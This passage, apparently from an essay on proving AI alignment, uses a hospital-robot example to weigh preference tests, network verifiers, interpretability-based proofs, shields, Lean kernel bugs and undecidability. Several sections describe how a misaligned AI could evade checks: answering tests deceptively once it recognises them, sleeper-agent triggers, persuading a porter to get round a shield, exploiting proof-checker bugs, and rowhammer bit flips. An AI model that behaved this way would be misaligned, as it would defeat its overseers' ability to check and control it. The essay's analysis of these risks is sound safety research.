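2. In each state, pair every best action with every worse one. For each action, calculate how much of each feature to expect if the human's best policy takes over afterwards.
3. Turn each pair into an inequality, which says that the best action must also be strictly better by the robot's weights.
4. Drop any inequality that follows from the others.

In the hospital, the long route takes two minutes more per trip and lowers the chance of a collision by 0.00095. If the robot counts each minute as a loss of m points and each collision as a loss of c points, it has to satisfy 0.00095 × c > 2 × m, so c must be more than about 2,105 times m. Asking whether the robot would rather arrive 2,200 minutes late or hit a patient can settle this. A robot that dislikes delay but still chooses to be late meets this requirement, and if it is rational, it will take the long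 route every time.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the robot's weights satisfy all the inequalities, every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the human. Under those weights, any departure from the human's best policy is worse for the robot, so a rational robot never departs from it. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot that cares about nothing would satisfy non-strict ones, since it rates all actions equally, and it could do anything.

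The proof seems to have a gap when the human is indifferent between two actions. Suppose the ward has two charging points, and the human doesn't mind which one the robot uses, but the robot strongly prefers the left-hand one. The test calculates the results of the short route as if the robot would follow the human's policy there, which happens to use the right-hand one. The robot passes, and then takes the short route to get to the left-hand charging point. A tester could close the gap by requiring the inequalities to hold for every policy that is optimal for the human.

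The tester doesn't have to see the weights directly. If there are k features, the tester can ask for the robot's reward in at most k states and solve for the weights. The tester can also ask about the robot's preferences between possible courses of events, as in the question about the patient.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments are enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states. Rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In each state in between, the robot can either stay there or gamble, moving to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the human values "medicine delivered late" at 0.7, the robot should stay in that state in the environment where its p is 0.65, and gamble in the one where it is 0.75. If the robot chooses correctly in every state of both environments, its rewards are within 0.05 of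 the human's. With a discount factor of 0.9, the human will then never lose more than 1 point out of a possible 10 through the robot's choices.

Each environment requires a question about every state, so the test is longer in practice than in theory. The theorem also seems not to account for a robot that cares about nothing, which could answer every question correctly by chance.

In the experiments, two preference questions were enough to test a robot in a small grid world with an island, water and a goal. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering about, and the other that it preferred walking on land to walking in water. In a driving simulation, the tester had to learn the human's values from answers to questions. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people,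 the accuracy was 72%.

### Robots that pass and still misbehave

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each minute it travels and 10,000 for a collision. It passes the hospital's test because the long route saves 9.5 points in expected collisions and loses 2 in time, which makes it better by 7.5 points. But suppose the robot also values battery charge, which the test didn't cover. If the short route saves charge worth 8 points, the robot will take the short route.

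Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They reply that the features can be very complex, and that a robot can sometimes notice that it lacks a feature it needs to understand what people tell it, and ask about it. That helps when the human cares about something the robot doesn't know about. In the battery example, the robot cares about something the human doesn't know about, so the human has no reason to ask.

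Real systems also make mistakes. A robot may rank the routes correctly and still turn into the ward because it plans badly. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester doesn't assume the robot is rational and can only watch what it does, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. A robot with a one-in-ten chance of taking the short route on each trip has a 12% chance of completing 20 test trips without taking it. More trips reduce this chance but never to zero.

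A more worrying possibility is that the robot answers differently because it is being tested. The theorem treats a question as a way of reading the robot's weights, but answering is also an action. If the robot expects that passing will get it into the hospital, where it can collect more of what it values, it has a reason to give the answers people want to hear, however many questions they ask. The test only works if the robot is rational, but rationality also gives a misaligned robot a reason to cheat once it understands what the test is for.

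To cheat selectively, an agent has to recognise tests, and language models could already do this fairly well in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model will cheat on it, but models can learn to behave differently during and after testing. Researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until some trigger appears. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports early signs that the internal features of such models interact in ways that could help to detect them, which requires looking inside the model instead of asking it questions.

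### Proofs about the network itself

A proof that starts from a network's weights can avoid the problem of cheating. The weights and the input determine the network's output, so a proof that covers every input in some range holds whether or not the input looks like a test.

The usual theorem is that for every input in a given region, the output satisfies some condition. To prove it, a verifier calculates how far each quantity in the network can vary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network calculate y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and then z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and therefore z between −4 and 4. This range for z is sound but wider than necessary, because z equals 2x₁ and so must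 lie between −2 and 2. Better methods track how each quantity depends on the inputs and get the exact range here.

If the bounds are still too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the region and checks each part separately. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

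The verifier Reluplex became known for its work on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five possible recommendations. One property Reluplex checked is that the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

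ACAS Xu is still a standard problem in the field's annual competition, but the time limit is now 116 seconds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. The networks ranged from artificial ones with about 100 parameters, which test the verifiers themselves, to a photograph classifier with 138 million.

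These are impressive results, but most of the properties proved have little to do with values. For image classifiers, the typical theorem is that a picture keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. This doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will recognise the same object from another angle. Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to resist somewhat larger pixel changes, gets only 57% of ordinary test images right, with a proof of robustness for 35%.

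The ACAS Xu properties come closer to a norm, because a false all-clear is a recognisable wrong. They were possible because five numbers describe the situation. A hospital robot with a camera would need a similar description of "a patient is in the way" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. (The proofs also usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although real chips round.)

### How much of this reaches language models

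Checking a language model on every possible input is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^47 texts that are only ten words or fragments long.

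Researchers have therefore verified smaller components. The 2026 competition included two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then draws the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, so a new paraphrase could land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

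*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tries something similar with larger classifiers that filter harmful prompts. For the GPT-2 classifier, the search for a strict guarantee found counterexamples instead. At the threshold that worked best, a weaker, probabilistic guarantee covered 90% of the harmful prompts for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. These percentages refer to a statistical model of harmful prompts, and people who want to get past a filter have no reason to write prompts that fit that model.

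Researchers can also prove things about a full-size model's answers to a single prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a word or fragment with a known probability. Their program searches for harmful branches, using a rough guide to where they are, and adds up their probabilities. Even if the guide is poor, the total is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, because missing a branch can only make the total too low.

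This gives a lower bound on the chance of harm, so it can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. An upper bound has to come from sampling instead. If 1,000 sampled answers are all harmless, the standard formula gives 99% confidence that the chance of harm is below about 0.0053. A service that receives the same prompt 1,000 times a day could still give about five harmful answers daily. The result also depends on the value model, because a classifier or a person has to decide which answers count as harmful.

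### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Perhaps a verifier could do better with an explanation of how the network works. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to produce such explanations by translating a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned these explanations into proofs.

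The study used 151 tiny versions of the transformer, the design behind language models, trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single layer and about 8,300 parameters. The explanation of how they do this is simple. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

Running a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences proves how accurate it is, without any explanation of how it works. With part of that explanation, a proof only has to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers, because if the network gets the relevant ones right, it must also get a more varied sequence right. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation.

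| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up variations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanations aren't quite complete, and a proof has to assume that whatever they leave out does as much damage as possible. In a real network, small unexplained effects mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't explain why has to allow for them all adding up. Gross and colleagues found that this can make the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the error itself. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models.

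Even the second proof leaves up to one sequence in 21 uncovered. That is acceptable for a network that compares numbers, but hostile people who interact with an agent may look for exactly the cases its proof doesn't cover.

Later work has extended the method, but not to models of practical size. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to a type of layer that the first networks lacked. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how one could derive a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network that rewrites the original network's internal activity as more readable features. The paper's main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for individual layers, but the bound for the full model was too loose to guarantee anything.

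Readable features can also mislead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes a safety auditor who blocks a request because the features indicate that it is about culturing a pathogen. After someone swaps in a synonym, the features indicate workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the readable stand-in can differ from the real network after synonym swaps. For GPT-2, the stand-ins became less faithful in later layers. Retraining one of them cut the proven bound on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived the swaps. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction after 21% of the smallest rewordings. Ladner and Althoff also had to check each layer separately, because they used verifiers that can't yet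 handle the full model.

No one has proved that a large language model has any particular values, and there is no agreed statement of what such a proof would have to show about the model's weights.

### Shields

The hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by using a *shield* instead of trying to prove anything about the robot's policy. A shield is a program between the agent and the world that blocks any action that would break a rule. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it would break a rule.

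The hospital's shield could count short trips. Before each trip, it calculates the risk for the whole shift if the robot takes its chosen route and then only long trips. If the result is above 0.01, the shield sends the robot the long way. It allows five short trips, which bring the risk to 0.0097, and blocks the sixth. No policy can exceed this limit, so the theorem covers a robot that follows a table, one that chooses at random, and one controlled by a language model. Agent-C and LEANGUARD are shields for tool calls, and the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI does the same job with a more ambitious world model.

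The proof now assumes little about the robot, but the hospital still has to know that every movement passes through the shield and that the robot can't change the count. Engineers can check both without understanding how the robot makes decisions. They need to know more about the robot if they want it to be useful, because this shield can't make it leave its dock.

In exchange, the proof relies more heavily on the world model. Suppose the real chance of a collision on a short trip is 0.002, twice the figure in the model. A robot that always takes the long route is unaffected, and its risk per shift is still 0.005. But the shield allows five short trips, and a robot that likes to save time will use all of them. The risk is then

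1 − 0.998^5 × 0.99995^95 ≈ 0.015,

and the limit is broken although the shield worked as designed. The world model now has to be right about everything the shield permits, including things a well-behaved robot would never do.

The model also has to include every way around the rule. If the robot can talk, it might persuade a porter to push it through the ward. The shield would not count this as a short trip, because being pushed is not one of the robot's actions in the model. A robot with no interest in getting around the shield would rarely find such a gap, so its values still matter in practice even though they don't appear in the theorem.

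### Agents that keep learning

A proof about a table or a network covers one version of the agent. If the robot keeps learning in the hospital, every update produces a new agent that the old proof doesn't describe. Even a small change, such as a sixth short trip per shift, can matter.

Developers can repeat the check after each update, and some methods make this fairly easy. The tester has to build Brown and colleagues' test only once, since the same questions work for any rational robot with the right features. But a robot that learns from being tested may learn the answers. Gross and colleagues divide each proof into an argument that holds for every network of the same design and a calculation with one network's weights. After further training, developers only have to repeat the calculation, as Gross and colleagues did for their 151 networks. If training has changed how the network works,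 the new bound is still true but may be too low to be useful.

A shield doesn't need to be checked again as long as the rule and the world model stay the same, because it never depended on the policy. The robot can even learn behind it from the start. But a robot that gets rewards for speed will tend to find any shortcut that the shield wrongly permits. (Agents that rewrite themselves on the strength of their own proofs raise further problems in logic.)

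Language-model agents can change without any training, because many of them save notes for later and their operators give them new instructions and tools. If the robot writes down that the ward is usually empty after nine in the evening, it may start taking the short route at night, even though its weights haven't changed. The check on language models crossing a frozen lake avoided this problem because it fixed the wording of the question and gave the model no memory. A proof about an agent with a memory must either treat the notes as part of the agent's state, which makes the number of states enormous, or hold no matter what the notes contain.

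## The verifier, the logic and the machine that runs the code

The hospital's collision proof is one line of arithmetic that anyone can check with a calculator. A proof that the shield's program counts short trips correctly, whatever the robot requests, would be much longer, and an AI might write it. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Nobody will read all of that, so anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the program that checks it.

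### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians had this problem before AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which depended on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right but could not check everything. Hales and a large team then turned it into a formal proof, which they finished in 2014. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

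A program checks a formal proof line by line, testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. This requires no understanding of the proof's strategy. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the Metamath system that has only 300 lines of code and whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

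It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kang and Kim point out that an AI can produce candidate proofs by any method, even guessing, and the checker will still judge each one correctly. The hospital could therefore accept a proof from an AI it doesn't trust.

In a well-known 1979 paper, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. Omohundro, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, blames their paper for setting computer science back by decades. Most of their objection no longer applies when a program can check the proof, because people don't have to read it. But somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem and decide whether it is the right one to prove.

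Even then, people have to trust that the logic is consistent and that the checker applies it correctly. They also have to trust the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the libraries the checker uses, and the processor it runs on.

### Why consistency is enough for "never"

Suppose we prove that the shield never allows a sixth short trip in a shift, using strong axioms about infinite sets. Some philosophers think such axioms are false. Even if they are right, this theorem still holds as long as the axioms are consistent.

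If the shield allowed a sixth short trip after some sequence of requests, a finite calculation would show it. The axioms would then prove both the theorem and its negation, so they would be inconsistent.

The argument doesn't work for "the robot eventually delivers the medicine", which no finite run can refute. Kurt Gödel's work implies that some consistent theories prove that a search will end when it never does. Consistency is enough if the claim includes a deadline. It is also enough for the hospital's collision limit, because a finite calculation determines whether the model meets it.

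Few logicians worry that the logics of the main proof assistants are inconsistent. A programming error in the checker is more likely and can do the same damage, because anyone who can get the checker to accept a proof of "false" can get it to accept a proof of anything, including that the robot is safe.

### Soundness bugs in Lean

This happened several times in 2026 to Lean, the proof assistant that LEANGUARD used. Lean's checker is called its *kernel*. Other programmers have written independent kernels for the same logic, including nanoda, in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. The table shows five bugs that people found with the help of AI, as described in the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (2026). Each made it possible to prove "false".

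| Found by | Fault | Fix | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Some definitions could contain variables that stood for nothing | Reject them | Running the kernel separately from the program that supplies the proof |
| Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel never checked certain type parameters, because they disappeared during processing | Check them | An up-to-date nanoda |
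| Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Store the result for each pair separately | nanoda |
| Selsam, with the same models | If the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it wasn't | Reject the expression | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Selsam, with the same models | A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the memory | Stop the counter at its limit | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

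Lean 4.33.0 (2026) fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which affected people who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Version 4.33.1 required a newer release of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older releases could make Lean accept false results.

Kumar's bug shows that an independent checker helps but can still accept a false proof. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25 Kumar published a "disproof" that passed both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it used two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left one expression unchecked. The old nanoda did check that expression, but its own bug let through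 exactly the kind of expression the proof contained. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

An honest mistake is very unlikely to get past two independent checkers in this way, but an AI that benefits from having its proofs accepted may search for a combination of bugs that lets an invalid proof past both. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), Selsam's three bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter when checking proofs from untrusted sources but not when people check their own work. That should reassure most mathematicians, but a hospital whose robot supplies its own safety proof is checking a proof from an untrusted source.

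The kernel can also be sound while the tools around it are not. Trail of Bits, a security company, got Lean to display blue check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, whose compiled version behaved differently from its logical definition.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The usual protection is to use more than one checker. A Lean presentation from June 2026 describes a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would expose alone.

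In October Lean began to ship with four extra kernels, and users can run them all with one command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of "false" unless set theory is inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler or the runtime. To guard against those, the developers had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would then need to exploit faults in two different compilers or runtimes at once.

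Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the assurance is partly circular. Still, an attacker who wants to fool all the kernels now has a much harder job than Kumar had in July. For an alignment proof, I would worry less about the kernel than about almost everything else in this section.

### Where verified software has failed

The best-known study of failures in verified software is by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs:

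- 11 were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, a server could crash while recovering from an earlier crash because its log was incomplete.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. But a bug outside the verified protocols can still make a user's data disappear.

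The proof of the seL4 microkernel, completed in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, covers the kernel's C code. Its developers state that it assumes the hardware works as described and that the start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management are correct. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler, but later work removed this assumption for some processors by verifying the compiled code. The proof was worth the effort, since it exposed 144 defects in the C code, compared with 16 found by testing.

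The assumption about hardware turned out to matter. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for the affected Intel processors, even though there was no error in its C code.

Neural network verifiers have a similar weakness because they usually ignore rounding. On most computers 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) searched close to the limits of what a verifier had certified and found images that the network misclassified, although the verifier had proved that none existed. They also constructed a network for which another kind of verifier gives wrong results, again because of rounding errors.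 A verifier can allow for the worst possible rounding, but this loosens its bounds.

In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified software. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both claims can be true, because the libraries also contain unverified code, which customers run too. The same year, testers found two bugs in a compression library that had proofs in Lean. One was in behaviour that the specification didn't cover, and the other was in Lean's runtime.

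Engineers can also test the boundary. Cedar is a language from Amazon for rules about who may access what. Its developers proved in Lean, for example, that Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. These proofs are about a model of Cedar, while customers use a separate program written in Rust. According to the presentation *Lean*, the developers compare the two on about 100 million random tests every night, and don't release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date. A hospital could do the same with its shield. Such tests wouldn't prove that the running program matches the model, but they would probably have caught many of the bugs in Fonseca's list.

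### Algorithms and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer saw a deeper problem than bugs at the boundary. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that a proof can establish something about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but never about a physical machine. Observation can support the claim that a chip behaves as its description says, but can't make it certain. He objected that the phrase "program verification" blurs this difference.

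Ten computer scientists objected in a joint letter that James Fetzer had misunderstood the field, since verification had never aimed to give an absolute guarantee about hardware. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic, and thought the public had a more flattering picture of verification than the researchers did. The logician Jon Barwise replied that there is a gap between the model and the physical object wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer's calculation is about a model of a bridge, but people still consider it useful.

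Fetzer was right about the logic, but I think Barwise's reply is more helpful. For accidental faults, the gap between algorithm and chip is usually small, and manufacturers have good evidence about how often chips fail. The gap is larger when someone is looking for faults. Since 2014 researchers have known that a program can flip bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as perfect doesn't cover this, and a capable AI might learn to do it.

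### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even if the hospital has a valid proof about a design, it still has to know that the robot at its door has that design. Dickson doubts that anyone can know this. Ammann quotes his objection that there is no straightforward way to confirm that the transistors and wires match those in the proof, or that there are no back doors or manufacturing defects. Checking is even harder with a chatbot, because the user never sees the computer.

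Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication. Roughly, a chip in the robot would hold a secret key and use it to sign a digital fingerprint of the software the robot is running. The hospital could then compare that fingerprint with the one in the proof certificate. A chip in a data centre could sign a chatbot's answers in the same way, so the user wouldn't need to see the machine.

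The chip has to resist tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that erase the chip's keys if they detect an attempt to open it, so that it can no longer sign anything. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a design for AI accelerators in which a separate processor checks compliance with agreed rules, and the main processor can load only instructions that have passed through the separate one. The design also includes a tamper-protected clock, and updates can require signatures from several parties, so that no single company or government could change the rules.

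This would be a fairly good way to find out whether someone has changed the software. But a signature can't reveal a back door that was in the chip before it left the factory. To find that, somebody would have to inspect the factory and take some of the chips apart. The software's fingerprint also stays the same when the robot's brakes wear out. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems require intensive and continuous inspections. He is probably right, but airlines accept such inspections for aircraft, so the better response is to budget for inspectors rather than give up on proofs. His stronger point is that AI companies may refuse to let outsiders examine their hardware and code so closely.

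### Proving and specifying with AI

Dickson also accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. He thinks major help from AI with those steps may arrive only with superintelligence, which would be too late.

He was right to expect progress on proofs. In her reply to him, Ammann cited an improvement from 26% to 63% in a year on a benchmark of competition mathematics. AI agents have since proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that formalising the classification took dozens of agents 24 days and uncovered errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Proofs like the one for seL4 should come to take far less effort.

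In both projects, however, mathematicians already knew what they wanted to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and people have agreed on what it means for centuries, whereas the hospital has no short, agreed definition of "good care".

The evidence on specifications is more mixed. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye and colleagues asked language models to write small programs, specifications for them, and proofs that the programs met the specifications. The best model got about half of the specifications right but fewer than 5% of the proofs, so AI was then better at specifying small programs than at proving things about them. But these were textbook tasks with known answers, and there is no known answer to check a hospital robot's specification against.

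In larger projects, code can pass Lean without stating the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, warns readers to test such code before drawing conclusions from it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that it passed Lean could easily think it did.

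*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't match the proof in the text. The paper distinguishes translating a proof of a statement already in Lean from translating a whole text, including its definitions and statements. The first is easier, because any proof that Lean accepts will do. For a hospital, too, it doesn't matter whether the Lean proof follows the English one, as long as the theorem is the right one. A mistake in translating the theorem itself is much worse, because Lean can't detect it.

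Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For numbers from 6 upwards, he replaced "the sum equals the number" with a condition that uses subtraction. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The pair 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the condition for every even number in the range. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, which was valid but proved a different statement from Goldbach's conjecture.

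The same slip could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose the specification gets the subtraction backwards and measures a medicine's lateness as the scheduled time minus the arrival time. In natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, every late delivery would then count as zero minutes late. A robot that is always late would satisfy the rule, and checking the proof with more independent kernels would not reveal the error.

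This also helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at proofs. It can try millions of times because the checker shows immediately whether each attempt has worked. No comparable check can show whether a specification expresses what people meant. I therefore think Dickson is right about where the difficulty lies, but too pessimistic about how soon AI can help. AI can already draft specifications and look for gaps in them, though people have to decide how to fill the gaps.

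Tegmark and Omohundro also want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. Ammann wants AI to help with world models too, but not to write them unsupervised, because a misaligned AI could build in errors that serve its own goals.

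People can also test a specification before trying to prove that a system meets it. For example, Karazoupis's false version of Goldbach's conjecture fails when tested on the number 20 with the primes 3 and 3. The hospital can write down a few dozen situations in which everyone agrees on the right answer, such as a robot that never leaves its dock, a medicine that arrives an hour late or a blocked doorway, and check whether the specification gives that answer. This takes an afternoon and requires no knowledge of Lean.

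## What undecidability theorems rule out and what they leave open

Once the hospital has a specification it trusts, it would like a program that can always determine correctly whether any given robot's software meets it. Work that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no such program can exist. Several recent papers use this result to draw pessimistic conclusions about proving advanced AI safe, but most of these conclusions go too far, because the hospital needs a proof about one robot, not a method that works for all possible software.

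### Rice's theorem

A question about programs is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The standard example is the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose an algorithm D always got this right. We could then write a program that runs D on its own code, runs forever if D outputs "it finishes", and stops if D outputs "it runs forever". D is wrong about this program either way, so D can't exist.

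In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly everything one might want to know about what programs compute. By *Rice's theorem*, any property of the function a program computes is undecidable, unless every program has the property or none does. The proof turns the question into the halting problem, and the same trick works for safety. Take any program M and write robot software that does two things:

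1. Run M while the robot is parked.
2. If M finishes, drive into the operating theatre.

This software obeys the rule "never enter the operating theatre" exactly if M runs forever. An algorithm that sorted all robot software into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a reduction of this kind to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. (Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only a program's outputs, while entering a theatre is an event during a run. Kang and Kim therefore use the reduction directly instead of citing the theorem.)

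### One failure against any number of passed tests

Even a million good runs can't establish a safety property, because the robot may enter the theatre on the next run, but a single bad run refutes it. Logicians call a claim Σ₁ if one example can establish it, and Π₁ if it says that every case passes some check. "This robot is unsafe" is Σ₁ and "this robot is safe" is Π₁. Kang and Kim note that "this theorem has a proof" is also Σ₁. An AI searching for proofs or security holes needs to succeed only once, whereas the people defending a system need to establish a claim about every case.

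Kang and Kim prove that even an AI that chooses the tests and decides when to stop testing will wrongly pass infinitely many unsafe programs. If there were only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions in the tester, which would then decide safety for every program. That is impossible because safety is undecidable.

For other kinds of rule, even violations can be impossible to confirm. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether every violation, or every case of compliance, has finite evidence that a machine can check. His results apply to the hospital as follows:

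| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the operating theatre | Yes | No |
| The public log reads the same whether or not a patient has an infection | No | No |
| The robot eventually answers every request | No | No |

The logs in the two cases may differ only in that one has stopped, and an outside observer cannot tell a stopped log from a slow one. An unanswered request may still get an answer, and an answer today is no evidence about whether the next request will get one. Pérez-Acle therefore suggests wording rules, where possible, so that the program complies by doing something observable. "Publish a signed approval before the first trip" is such a rule, because a finite record can permanently establish that the program complied.

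He also measured how often short tests fail on ordinary programs. Of 2.2 million random programs, leaving out those whose status he couldn't settle, about 1.6% broke a "never" rule. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. Violations in random programs usually appear early, then, but this is only mildly reassuring, since an AI or an attacker who wants to pass a test won't write programs at random.

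### Proving one program safe

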